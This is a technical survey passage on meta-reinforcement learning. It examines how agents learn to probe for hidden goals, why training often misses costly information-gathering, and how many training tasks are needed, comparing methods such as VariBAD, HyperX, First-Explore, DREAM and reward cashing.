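These results show that memory-based agents can infer a goal within a few steps while controlling a complicated body. They provide much less evidence about probing, because the agent gets informative rewards whatever it does. Three of the tasks have only two possible goals, forward and backward, and the first few movements reveal which one applies.

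The hidden-speed task is even easier in this respect. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, give its reward as

$$r_t = -|v_t - v_{\text{goal}}| - 0.05\,\|a_t\|^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the current speed, $v_{\text{goal}}$ the hidden target between 0 and 3, and $a_t$ the action. While the body is standing still, the first term is simply minus the target speed, and the agent can calculate the second from its own action. A single reward can therefore reveal the goal exactly, before the agent has done anything to look for it.

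On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, VariBAD succeeded in the first episode of every test of reaching for a hidden position or pushing an object to one. The best earlier success rates were 48% for reaching and 87% for pushing, after ten episodes. On a harder task, picking up an object and placing it at a hidden position, VariBAD succeeded only 29% of the time, and the agents in 14 of the 20 training runs learned nothing. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little during training, a problem that their later method HyperX addresses.

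### Sweeping a semicircle

A task that gives no reward until the agent is close to the goal is a better test of search. In one such task, a point robot starts at the center of a semicircle of radius 1, and the goal is somewhere on the arc. In Dorfman and colleagues' version, the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step within 0.2 of the goal and 0 otherwise. It can move up to 0.1 per step in each of two directions and has two episodes of 60 steps.

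An agent that knows where the goal is walks straight to it from the center. An efficient searcher walks to one end of the arc and follows it to the other, passing every possible goal. Reaching the first end takes at most 10 steps and following the arc takes at most 32 more, so a complete sweep fits into the first episode.

PEARL instead keeps one guess for a whole episode. A wrong guess rules out only the part of the arc within 0.2 of where the robot ends up, about an eighth of it, so in the worst case PEARL needs eight or more episodes to find a goal that a sweep would find in one. When Zintgraf and colleagues ran both kinds of agent on a similar version of the task, VariBAD searched along the arc and found the goal much sooner than PEARL.

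The sweep is clearer evidence of deliberate search than most paths on the grid, because an agent that started from the center and knew the goal would not follow the arc. An agent that drew a new guess each time it reached the last one would keep cutting across the semicircle. But a certainty-equivalent agent would also follow the arc after reaching it, since the nearest unchecked goals are always just ahead.

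The difference is where the agent joins the arc. If it starts at one end, it travels an average of about 1.6 units along the arc before reaching the goal, ignoring the goal's width. If it starts in the middle, it searches one half and, if the goal isn't there, cuts back to search the other, for an average of about 2.3 units. A certainty-equivalent agent has little reason to prefer a place near the end, because it values each place only for the chance that the goal is there.

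#### Learning to search from agents that never had to

Dorfman and colleagues made the problem harder by not letting their agent act during training. It learned only from the recorded training histories of many ordinary agents, each learning to reach its own fixed goal. Most of the recordings therefore showed agents walking directly to a goal, while the new agent had to learn to search for one. Their method, BOReL, combines VariBAD's approximate belief with an algorithm that can learn from recorded data.

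The recordings had a flaw that would have led an agent to false beliefs about where the goal was. An agent that had learned to reach its goal went to one part of the arc and found a reward there, so in these recordings, going to a place was itself evidence that the goal was there. Demonstrations by someone who knows the goal cause the same problem. An agent trained on the unmodified data believed that the reward was at the first point it visited on the arc, even though it had found nothing there.

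Dorfman and colleagues call the underlying problem *MDP ambiguity*. If one recording shows a reward on the left and another shows a reward on the right, they could come from two tasks with one reward each or from a single task with both. There is no way to tell which from the data unless the agent also visits the right in some recording from the first task.

They solved this by taking the path recorded for one goal and calculating the rewards it would have earned under another. The relabeled data contain many visits to places without a reward, so a visit no longer implies that the goal is there. Relabeling requires knowing the reward functions of the training tasks, which is usually easy in a simulator. When tasks differ in dynamics, relabeling isn't possible, and the designer has to run each recorded policy in other tasks as well.

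With relabeling, the agent searched along the semicircle in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. It earned more reward over the two episodes than PEARL, even though PEARL could collect new data during training. A simulated four-legged robot learned the same kind of search. Its average return was 172 when the recordings started from a wide range of positions and 99 when they all started from the same position. It still did some searching in the second case.

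Dorfman and colleagues chose tasks in which good search is easy to recognize and judged it from the agent's paths. On the semicircle, the paths show that the agent sweeps the arc, but they did not calculate the optimum, so they did not establish that this sweep is the best possible.

The amount of data is another limitation. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (2021) notes that BOReL used 400 million recorded steps for the hidden-speed task. With only 240,000 steps of lower quality, BOReL did worse than in the original experiments.

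### Exact updates for a simplified task model

VariBAD's belief is approximate in two ways. The encoder has to learn how to update it, and the result is always a Gaussian. You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, replace the learned update with an exact calculation. Their method, GLiBRL, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features plus noise,

$$r = w^{\top} \phi(s, a, s') + \text{noise}.$$

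A neural network learns the features $\phi$, which are the same for all tasks, while the weights $w$ differ from task to task. If the belief about $w$ starts as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and precision matrix $\Lambda$ (a high precision means low uncertainty), then each new observation changes it to

$$\Lambda' = \Lambda + \phi\phi^{\top}, \qquad \mu' = \Lambda'^{-1}\left(\Lambda\mu + \phi\, r\right).$$

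GLiBRL models state transitions in the same way and also infers the amount of noise. The probability of the data has an exact formula, so GLiBRL doesn't need the ELBO. The order of observations no longer matters, so the method works well with learning algorithms that reuse old data.

The update is exact only if the linear model is correct, and a single hidden goal fits that model poorly. The formula for $\Lambda'$ does not contain the reward, so apart from the overall noise level, the remaining uncertainty depends on where the agent has been and not on what it found there. On the grid, visiting an empty cell should rule out only that cell, while finding the goal should rule out every other cell.

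GLiBRL's policy also receives only the means, which the method rescales to a nearly constant length. You and Kurniawati report that giving the policy the uncertainties as well made training very unstable. The policy may therefore get a good estimate of the task but no direct measure of how reliable it is, and whether to probe depends on that reliability.

GLiBRL still does well on standard benchmarks. On three running tasks, it matched or beat VariBAD, RL² and a transformer agent while using a tenth as many training steps. It also had the highest overall success rate on two sets of robot-arm tasks that tested agents on kinds of task absent from training. But these experiments do not compare GLiBRL with a Bayes-optimal policy. The goals in the running tasks also become clear almost at once, so the results show better learning and task inference, not better search.

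### Planning with a belief that changes

VariBAD's policy chooses each action in one pass through a network. An agent could instead simulate several possible futures before acting, and update its belief within each simulation. de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, do this with a technique called sequential Monte Carlo:

1. The planner makes several copies, called particles, of the current state and belief.
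2. For each particle, it draws an action from the policy, uses the learned model to simulate the reward and next state, and updates the belief as if these had really happened.
3. It gives more weight to particles with high rewards and promising future values. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, so that good futures multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. After a few steps, the first actions of the surviving particles tell the agent what to do now. They also serve as examples for training the policy.

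Because step 2 updates the belief, the planner can find a good probe, such as reading the sign at the locking doors. A planner that kept the belief fixed would be certainty-equivalent. According to de Vries and colleagues, an earlier method that added planning to VariBAD kept it fixed.

They tested the method on a grid much like VariBAD's, but with random starting positions and six episodes of 10 steps. Over 30 training runs, agents that simulated 32 particles four steps ahead did significantly better than those that simulated 8 particles one step ahead. The second task was to find the highest value of an unknown function in 20 tries. All the agents looked only one step ahead on this task, and those that used more particles did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the noise from using few particles helped the agents explore during training.

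These results don't establish that planning brings agents closer to the optimum than VariBAD. The agents with less planning did not reach the optimum on the grid, and on both tasks performance leveled off and then declined slightly as training continued. In de Vries and colleagues' example, the agent's path concentrates on the goal by episodes five and six, but this can't be compared directly with VariBAD's third episode because the episodes are shorter and the starts are random. The comparison with RL² isn't informative either, because their RL² agents failed to learn at all, possibly because of poor tuning.

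De Vries (2026) found in the dissertation *Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that ordinary recurrent agents do not represent their uncertainty properly, because it is mixed into the network's activity in a form that is hard to use. De Vries presents a way to extract this uncertainty as an explicit distribution, which is also the subject of *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025). A designer could then add an explicit belief to a recurrent agent instead of building the agent around one from the start.

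## Why training often misses probing that costs reward first

When an agent searches a grid or an arc, each step may reach the goal as well as reveal something about it. Even a clumsy search therefore earns some reward, and training can improve it gradually. Reading a sign, by contrast, lowers the return at once and raises it later only if the agent acts on what it has read, which an untrained network can't yet do. So agents often learn to ignore the sign, even when the Bayes-optimal policy always reads it.

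### The arithmetic of the trap

Take the locking doors with even odds and a perfect sign. Reading subtracts $c$ from the reward, and the agent then picks the right door with probability $q$. A well-trained agent has a $q$ of 1. A network with random weights has not yet connected the sign with the doors, so its $q$ is about 0.5. Reading earns $q - c$ on average and guessing earns 0.5, so reading pays only if

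$$q > 0.5 + c.$$

With $c = 0.1$, an untrained agent earns 0.4 when it reads the sign and 0.5 when it doesn't. Training therefore makes reading rarer, although an agent that used the sign properly would earn 0.9.

The damage goes further, because an agent can only practice using signs that it reads. Let $p$ be the probability of reading. The expected return and its derivatives are

$$J = p\,(q - c) + (1 - p)\cdot 0.5, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = q - c - 0.5, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = p.$$

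Until $q$ passes the threshold, the first derivative is negative, so training pushes $p$ down. As $p$ falls, the second derivative, which is the pressure to use the sign correctly, falls too. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

Whether the agent escapes depends on which skill changes faster. Suppose training follows the exact gradient of $J$ with respect to the log-odds of $p$ and $q$, starting with both at 0.5 and $c = 0.1$. If both adjust at the same rate, $p$ dips only to 0.49 before $q$ reaches 0.6, and the agent goes on to read every time. If $q$ adjusts a hundred times more slowly, $p$ first falls below 0.001. With the exact gradient, $p$ still recovers eventually because it never reaches zero. A real training run can only estimate the gradient noisily from a limited number of trials, and when $p$ is that low, hardly any of those trials include a reading to learn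 from.

In practice, we should expect a network to learn $q$ slowly. To use a sign, it has to interpret the sign, remember it and find its way to the right door, but to avoid the sign it only has to drop one action.

Norman and Clune give two general conditions for training to miss useful probing: the best policy must give up immediate reward to explore, and exploring must increase total reward only when the agent reliably exploits what it finds. RL² can still learn to probe when exploring increases total reward even with unreliable exploitation, as on Kuo and colleagues' oracle bandit.

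### Exploring among ways to explore

An agent explores within an episode to find out its goal. Training has a separate exploration problem, because it must try different ways of exploring to find the best one. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) calls this second problem *meta-exploration*. Reward lost during meta-exploration doesn't matter in itself, since only the finished agent's return counts.

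In their Treasure Mountain task, an agent searches for a treasure that lies somewhere on a circle of radius 1. The agent starts at the bottom of the circle and has 100 steps, each of which can move it up to 0.1 along each of two axes. Each step at the treasure adds 10 to the reward, and each step elsewhere subtracts about 5. The agent can follow the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb a mountain in the middle, where it observes the treasure's coordinates. Steps on the mountain subtract up to 0.5 more than steps on flat ground.

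By a rough count, an agent finds the treasure in 27 steps on average if it follows the circle, and in 18 if it climbs the mountain first. Each step saved adds 15 to the reward, so climbing gains well over 100, while the mountain's extra penalty is only about 2 in total. An untrained agent that climbs but can't yet interpret the coordinates still has to search the circle, starting about 18 steps late. It ends up with about 270 less reward, mostly because of the delay.

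VariBAD and RL² learned to follow the circle in all 10 of their training runs. So did a third agent whose belief network learned from the treasure's true position. HyperX, which Zintgraf and colleagues built on VariBAD, learned to climb in all 10 of its runs.

### The two HyperX bonuses

HyperX changes only the reward during training. At each step the agent receives

$$R^+ + \lambda_h\, r^{\text{hyper}} + \lambda_e\, r^{\text{error}}, \qquad r^{\text{hyper}} = \left\| f(s, b) - g(s, b) \right\|^2,$$

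where $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_e$ are weights.

The first bonus rewards the agent for reaching new hyper-states, which are combinations of a physical state and a belief. The network $f$ is trained to match the outputs of $g$, a network with fixed random weights, on every hyper-state the agent visits. It matches them closely on familiar hyper-states and poorly on new ones, so the mismatch measures novelty. Returning to a familiar physical state with a different belief counts as a new hyper-state.

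The second bonus is the decoder's error in predicting the latest reward and observation from the current belief. The encoder has already used both to compute that belief, so the error fades once the encoder and decoder have learned to represent them. Until then, the bonus rewards the agent for visiting places where outcomes differ from task to task, such as the mountain top. Training gradually reduces the weights on both bonuses to zero, so that the final policy maximizes the real reward.

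On Treasure Mountain, the agent first explored along the circle. It then discovered the mountain top and stayed there to collect the error bonus, so its real return fell. It later learned to make its observation there and then leave. Seven of 10 runs learned to climb with the error bonus alone, but none did with the novelty bonus alone. The novelty bonus failed because early beliefs contain no information about the task, and the mountain top stopped being novel before the agent could use what it observed there.

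A grid world with three rooms shows why a novelty bonus has to depend on the agent's belief as well as its location. The world has three goals, worth 1, 10 and 100 per step, and the second and third each become available only after the agent has reached the one before. The first and third are in the middle room and the second is in an outer room. VariBAD found the first goal and stayed there. With a bonus for new locations, it found the second and stayed there, because it had already explored the middle room. HyperX gives a bonus for new combinations of location and belief, so after its belief changed it went back to the middle room and found the third goal.

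### An exact belief is not enough

These failures could have come from poor inference, since an agent that can't interpret evidence gains nothing from gathering it. Zintgraf and colleagues tested this with a simulated body that had 200 steps to run either forward or backward, with each direction equally likely to be the correct one. Within 5 units of the start, it received only a small penalty for effort. Beyond that, its reward depended on its velocity in the correct direction.

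The best policy runs in one direction and turns around if the reward shows that the direction is wrong. An agent that never turns around gains about as much reward in one task as it loses in the other, and the effort of running lowers its reward in both. Until it learns to turn around, it earns more by staying near the start.

The correct belief is easy to compute here. It stays at even odds until the body leaves the central zone and then becomes certain. The researchers gave this exact belief to one agent, so that it faced an ordinary MDP over hyper-states:

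| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| RL² | −0.7 |
| VariBAD | −1.1 |
| HyperX | 819.6 |
| Exact belief | −3.0 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new locations | 639 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new hyper-states | 824 |

The agent with the exact belief also failed, so inference was not the obstacle. It succeeded once a bonus made it try the right behavior. When the bonus rewarded only new locations, agents left the central zone, but those that went the wrong way often returned to it and stopped.

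Better inference still helps once an agent explores. RL² has no explicit belief, so its novelty bonus was based on its memory, and it reached only 477. The bonuses also help less on tasks that already give frequent, informative rewards. On the robot-arm task of picking up and placing an object, HyperX raised the success rate from VariBAD's 29% to 43%, and the number of runs that learned anything from 6 to 9 out of 20. When only success was rewarded, one run in 20 learned anything with either method.

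### When reward punishes exploration

A temporary bonus can help an agent through a period of training when reward is rare. Norman and Clune argue that it can still fail when exploring brings negative reward, because that penalty remains after the bonus fades. They built three tasks of this kind, and for two of them they also made a version in which exploring loses no reward on average.

One task is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The average rewards of the other nine come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull adds noise. The best of those nine gives about 1.5 on average, so it is worth finding, but pulling an untried arm gives 0.5 less on average than the fixed arm. In the free version, the fixed arm gives 0, so pulling an untried arm loses nothing on average.

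In the second task, Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent has ten episodes of nine steps in a 9×9 grid. Eight objects lie at unknown places, each with a value drawn evenly from −4 to 2. A new object is worth −1 on average, and one in three is worth having, with an average value of 1. If the agent returns to each good object in $n$ later episodes, finding an object is worth

$$-1 + \frac{n}{3},$$

which is positive only when $n$ is more than 3. With nine episodes left, the agent has to return to good objects more than a third of the time for exploration to pay. In the free version, values run from 0 to 2.

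The third task, Ray Maze, lasts four episodes. The agent navigates by measured distances to the walls and can visit one of three marked places per episode. Each place gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and its reward stays the same for that maze. Visiting a new place in the first episode is worth −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5 on average if the agent returns whenever the place is good. After one bad place, trying a second is worth 0.2. After two, trying the third is worth −0.1, so the best policy is then to stop visiting places. This policy's total reward averages at most 0.64.

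| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – | 123.3 |
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – | 122.7 |
| Treasure rooms, values from −4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | – |
| Treasure rooms, values from 0 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 | – |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | – |

Four of the five RL² runs on the first bandit pulled the fixed arm every time and earned exactly 50. Lowering that arm's payoff to zero more than doubled RL²'s average score, even though the other arms paid no more than before. In the treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD hardly moved when objects gave negative reward on average, and in Ray Maze they turned in place.

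RL² and HyperX also did poorly when the penalty for exploring was small. Norman and Clune tested them in treasure rooms where a new object was worth about −0.4 on average, so a little more than one return visit would justify finding it. RL² earned 0.4 and HyperX 0.8, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore.

In the treasure rooms, HyperX moved around more than the others, but mostly over cells it had already visited, and it didn't learn to return to good objects. As its bonuses faded, it too learned to stay put. Training it ten times longer produced the same sequence, only more slowly.

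#### How First-Explore avoids the trap

First-Explore trains two policies that share most of one transformer. The *exploit* policy is trained to earn as much reward as possible in a single episode, given the record of earlier exploration. The *explore* policy gets credit for the reward the exploit policy earns next, not for its own.

During training, the two policies take turns. If an exploit episode beats every earlier one with the same goal, the explore policy learns to imitate the exploration just before it. The exploit policy learns to imitate its own episodes that match or beat the best so far. A weak exploit policy therefore makes good exploration harder to recognize, but doesn't penalize that exploration.

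After training, the researchers try different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number $k$ with the highest total return. The finished agent explores for $k$ episodes and then exploits for the rest. In the first treasure rooms, it explored for two episodes and earned 2.0. An agent that explored perfectly in the first episode and then only exploited could earn at most 1.78.

First-Explore also outscored the other methods on the versions where exploring didn't sacrifice reward, so its separate policies can't explain its whole advantage. It also used a different network and learning rule. The drop in each older method's score when exploring did sacrifice reward is cleaner evidence of the trap.

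#### The price of separate policies

First-Explore's explore policy learns to help only the next exploit episode, so its exploration is *myopic*. Norman and Clune give the example of mapping a plain over four days, starting from the center each morning. A spiral covers as much new ground as possible on the first day, but later trips have to cross ground already mapped. Mapping one quarter of the plain each day avoids this problem and covers just as much on the first day, but First-Explore's training does not favor it over the spiral.

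The agent also explores for a fixed number of episodes, even if it finds what it needs in the first. Because penalties don't affect the explore policy, the agent may do serious damage while exploring. Norman and Clune mention a robot cook whose experiments with a new recipe endanger people or wreck the kitchen.

Separating exploration from exploitation also helps less when the agent must probe and commit within one episode. At the locking doors with a single attempt, the exploit policy itself would have to read the sign and then choose, and its reward for the episode would include the penalty $c$, which recreates the original trap. The separation helps when a fresh episode follows the exploration, but then the agent has no need to hedge.

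### Removing the penalty may not help

Leaving the reward from exploratory episodes out of the return, as in E-RL², removes the $c$ that reading subtracts. But even with $c = 0$, reading doesn't raise the return at $q = 0.5$, so training doesn't favor reading until the agent can use the sign.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional scene that the agent observes through images. The agent first has an unscored episode to explore, in which it can find a sign behind a barrier that shows one of three colors. It later gets a reward of 1 for collecting an object of that color, −1 for collecting the wrong object and 0 for taking nothing. An agent that ignores the sign and guesses a color is right a third of the time and averages −1/3, so it learns to avoid the objects. Once it avoids them, it gains nothing from reading the sign. Three methods that train exploration and exploitation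 together, including E-RL² and VariBAD, all ended up with a return near 0.

Their own method, DREAM, did learn to read the sign. It requires a label that identifies each training task, and uses it as follows:

1. An exploitation policy receives a code computed from the task label and learns to earn reward. A penalty on the information in the code discourages it from keeping details that don't affect the reward.
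2. A decoder learns to predict this code from the record of an exploratory episode.
3. An exploration policy earns a reward for each step that makes the decoder's prediction more accurate, minus a small penalty for taking the step.
4. On a new task without a label, the exploration policy gathers evidence, the decoder turns it into a code, and the exploitation policy acts on that code.

In the door example, step 1 would teach the agent to go through the right door before it had read the sign. Step 3 would then reward it for reading the sign, based only on the information gained. Liu and colleagues prove that, with flexible enough networks and a long enough exploratory episode, the best solution to these separate objectives matches the informed policy's return in the later episodes.

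They also prove that the separation can greatly reduce the amount of training needed. In their example, one action reveals the task and the others reveal nothing. A version of RL² with a table instead of a network first assigns the revealing action a low value, because it can't yet use what the action reveals. It then takes that action only through its occasional random choices. If it chooses at random among eight actions 10% of the time, it takes the revealing action once in 80 episodes on average. DREAM's decoder learns what the action reveals without waiting for the exploitation policy, and the saving grows exponentially with the number of steps.

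Two grid worlds show what DREAM's exploration policy learns. In one, four buses lead to four possible destinations in an order that changes from task to task, and a map reveals the order. DREAM visited the map first and later took the right bus. An agent using posterior sampling would ignore the map, just as it ignores the sign at the doors. In the other, extra buses led to irrelevant places. DREAM ignored them, but a version without the penalty on information wasted its exploration riding them.

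DREAM is restricted by its reliance on labels. The exploitation policy learns very little from a label that appears only once, so Norman and Clune doubt that DREAM would work when every training task is unique. Zintgraf and colleagues add that if reward is too rare for the exploitation policy to learn anything, its code gives the exploration policy nothing useful to look for.

*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) also separates inference from exploration, but for problems where the whole task is to identify the hidden answer. One network learns to infer the answer from the record. When the number of observations is fixed, the exploring policy is rewarded only at the end, by the probability of the most likely answer. This makes evidence valuable from the start, but it would be the wrong objective at the doors if reading lost more reward than the information helped the agent gain.

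Another option is to keep one policy and adjust how much later episodes count. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model over three successive attempts at a task. Their default cross-episode discount is 0.6, so a reward on the next attempt counts 60% as much as one on the current attempt. A higher value makes giving up reward on the first attempt more worthwhile. Between attempts, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt's reward also trains the model to write these reflections.

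The method raised success rates over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shop. The Sokoban gain can't come from uncovering hidden information, because the whole board is visible, so the scores alone don't measure probing. At the doors, a pretrained language model that can already follow a written clue starts with $q$ well above 0.5 and may never enter the trap.

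### Probing or useful randomness?

A result from Rentschler and Roberts seems to contradict all this. Agents they trained for the reward of the current episode alone still explored in three-armed bandits, with no appreciable loss of reward. They had expected agents to explore only if training credited them with the later benefits. In a grid world, training this way lowered performance from 0.67 to 0.41, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an agent that always wins scores 1.

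In the bandits, the objective did not reward probing for information, because each learned action value was the expected immediate reward, with nothing added for what a pull might reveal. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that probing arises instead because the transformer's estimates vary with the details of its record, much as if it sampled a possible reward for each action and chose the action with the highest. They call this *pseudo-Thompson sampling*.

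Their measurements fit that explanation. Before each test, they filled the transformer's memory with a record of random actions. In the same bandit, different records led to different choices at first, and the choices became more consistent as evidence accumulated. This is useful randomness rather than probing, since an agent can gain from varying its choices without doing so to get information.

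The evidence from the grid world is less clear because each episode lasts many steps. An agent can search for the goal early in an episode and collect the reward before it ends, so searching would be worthwhile even if later episodes didn't count. But the improvement from 0.41 to 0.67 when later episodes did count suggests that some useful exploration depends on credit across episodes.

The training data also kept these agents out of the trap. Rentschler and Roberts trained them on recordings of uniformly random actions, so every action kept appearing in the data however low its estimated value. In terms of the doors, $p$ stayed fixed while $q$ improved. An agent that collects its own data has no guarantee that every action will keep appearing.

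Random exploration can do nearly as well as First-Explore when any unfamiliar arm might be the best one. On Norman and Clune's bandit with a fixed arm, Thompson sampling earned 123 and First-Explore 128. A sign or an oracle arm is never the best choice for immediate reward, so sampling rewards gives no reason to choose it. Training agents on a task with a sign or an oracle arm, for the current episode alone and with one action per episode, would be a much clearer test of whether they can learn to probe without credit for future rewards.

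### Paying for information when it arrives

The trap exists because reading is penalized immediately and rewarded only after the agent has learned a second skill. Ambrogioni's *predictive reward cashing* moves the reward forward. Let $v^c(s, b)$ be the expected return of an agent that draws one goal from its current belief and pursues it to the end, learning nothing more. The agent trains on

$$\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma\, v^c(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) - v^c(s_t, b_t)$$

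instead of $r_t$, so it is paid as soon as new evidence improves its prospects.

At the doors, $v^c$ is 0.5 before reading and 1 after reading a perfect sign. With $c = 0.1$ and no discounting, reading earns an immediate −0.1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. Guessing earns 0 on average, because the agent expects a reward of 0.5 but loses 0.5 when the episode ends. The advantage of reading is 0.4, as in the original problem, but it no longer depends on whether the agent can use the sign yet.

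An unreliable sign gives a smaller immediate reward. If it is right four times in five, $v^c$ rises only to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the immediate reward is 0.18 before the penalty. The sign's true value is 0.3, and the agent has to learn to expect the remaining 0.12, which it receives when it chooses the likelier door.

Ambrogioni tested reward cashing in a T-shaped maze, where one arm gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives −7. A cue at the foot of the maze shows which arm is which. Agents trained by ordinary learning with an exact belief walked toward the arms but stopped short of them, for a total reward of zero. With reward cashing, agents learned to visit the cue first in most of the 15 runs. In a larger task on a 7×7 grid with a map in the center, agents with reward cashing earned 15.3, compared with 10.4 for ordinary learning, and only they learned to seek out the map. On a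 3×3 grid, where looking around is easy, reward cashing was barely better than Thompson sampling.

The method requires values for how well the best policy for one goal does when another goal is the true one. In these small problems, Ambrogioni could compute those values or learn them alongside the policy. The experiments also used exact beliefs, so they don't show how well the method works when a network has to learn the belief at the same time.

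#### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Moving reward forward is safer than adding a bonus for information. Suppose reading reduces reward by 0.6, so that guessing is optimal, and a designer adds a permanent bonus of 0.2 for reading. Reading then earns 0.6 in total and guessing 0.5, so the agent learns to read when it should guess. With reward cashing, reading earns −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 and guessing earns 0, so guessing is still the better choice.

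Lidayan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider *potential-based* bonuses of the form $\gamma \phi(h_{t+1}) - \phi(h_t)$, where $\phi$ assigns a number to each history, and so can depend on the agent's belief. Over $H$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \phi(h_{t+1}) - \phi(h_t)\big] = \gamma^H \phi(h_H) - \phi(h_0).$$

If $\phi$ is zero at the end, only $-\phi(h_0)$ remains. The agent can't change that term, so the same policy is still Bayes-optimal. Lidayan and colleagues show that every bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one problem. Reward cashing has the required form, with $v^c$ as the potential. The HyperX bonuses don't, so they have to fade to zero.

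The guarantee covers which policy is best, but training may still fail to find that policy. In Lidayan and colleagues' meta-training experiment, agents made the opposite mistake and explored too much. They had ten pulls on two arms that paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and early in training they switched arms too often. A potential equal to the number of times they had pulled whichever arm paid out first helped them correct this sooner and still reach the best policy. Using the same count as an ordinary bonus made them stick with that arm even when it was the worse one, and they never reached the best policy.

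## What happens when training goals are few or the new goal is unfamiliar

An agent that escapes every trap in training can still fail afterwards because its training goals were too few or too alike. Standard evaluations can miss this because, as Hoppmann and Scholz describe, researchers normally test on held-out tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

### Three goals on a circle

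The theory assumes that training draws a new goal from $p(g)$ each time, but many designers have only a fixed list of $N$ goals and draw from it repeatedly. The policy with the highest training return is then Bayes-optimal for a different distribution, which gives each goal on the list a probability of $1/N$ and every other goal zero.

Suppose a robot starts at the center of a circle of radius 1. The goal can be anywhere on the circle, but in training it is always at one of three evenly spaced points. The straight line between two of these points is 1.73 units long, and the arc is 2.09. Under the best policy for these three goals, the robot therefore walks to one point, then straight to the second and the third, without searching the arcs between them. It travels 2.73 units on average, compared with 3.09 if it followed the arcs.

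If the goal is instead at a random point on the circle, and the robot must pass within 0.2 units to find it, its three-point route comes close enough to only about 22% of the circle. Once the robot has checked all three points without finding the goal, its training no longer determines what it does next.

Adding goals to the list helps quickly here. With twelve evenly spaced goals, the arc between neighbors is only 1% longer than the straight line, so the best route for the list nearly traces the circle, passing within 0.2 of 98% of its points. The robot would still be checking a list of twelve points, but an observer would conclude that it had learned to search the whole circle.

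### How many training goals are enough

Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, compared the best policy for $N$ sampled tasks with the true Bayes-optimal policy. Written for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, their first bound is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; R_{\max}\, T \sqrt{\frac{2 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

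where the shortfall is in expected return on new tasks from the same distribution, $T$ is the horizon and $\Pi$ is the set of deterministic policies with memory. A policy has to specify an action for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with $T$. With two states, two actions, two reward values and ten steps, there are about a billion histories. To guarantee a shortfall of at most a tenth of the maximum total reward, the formula requires about 150 billion training tasks.

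Most problems need far fewer training tasks, but Tamar and colleagues prove that some require exponentially many. In their example, each task has a hidden binary code of $T$ digits. The states the agent passes through usually reveal the code, and the outcome depends only on whether the agent's last action is the right one for that code. If all codes are equally likely, a random sample of $2^T$ tasks misses about 37% of the codes. When a missing code comes up, the agent identifies it correctly but has never learned which action goes with it.

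This example is so hard because knowing the answer for one code doesn't help predict the answer for another. Tamar and colleagues also show that penalizing extreme action probabilities can help, because the best policy then depends less on any single training task. However, their guarantee for this method requires that every outcome possible in one task is possible in all of them. A hidden prize breaks this condition if visiting a cell always reveals whether the prize is there, because finding a given cell empty is then impossible in the task where that cell holds the prize but possible in every other task.

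On a circle, neighboring goals call for similar behavior, and Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, make use of such similarity. They first estimate the whole goal distribution by placing a small bell curve over each training goal and adding the curves up, then find the best policy for that estimate. If $\hat{p}$ is the estimate, the shortfall is at most

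$$2 R_{\max} T\, \|p - \hat{p}\|_1,$$

where the last factor measures the total disagreement between the two distributions and never exceeds 2. A bare list of points has the maximum disagreement with a continuous circle, however long the list is, so the bound promises nothing until the estimate spreads some probability into the gaps.

With bell curves of the right width, the bound shrinks in proportion to

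$$\left(\frac{\log N}{N}\right)^{\frac{1}{2+d}}$$

for a smooth goal distribution, where $d$ is the number of quantities needed to describe a goal. A point on a circle needs only its angle, so $d = 1$, and halving the bound takes about 8 times as many training goals, ignoring the logarithm. With two quantities it takes 16 times as many, and with ten it takes about 4,000 times as many. The dependence on the horizon is only linear. Rimon and colleagues also prove a version for goals that have many coordinates but vary mainly along a few directions, in which the smaller number determines the exponent.

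They tested the idea on the semicircle task with VariBAD, which normally draws new goals throughout training. Here it had to reuse a fixed list. In a modified version, the agent also trained on imaginary goals, which the researchers generated by smoothing over VariBAD's task codes and letting the decoder supply the rewards. They then measured the return on 50 new goals:

| Training goals | VariBAD | With imaginary goals |
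|---|---|---|
| 10 | Poor | Poor |
| 20 | Intermediate | Modestly better |
| 30 | Intermediate | Modestly better |
| 40 | Near the optimum | No further gain |

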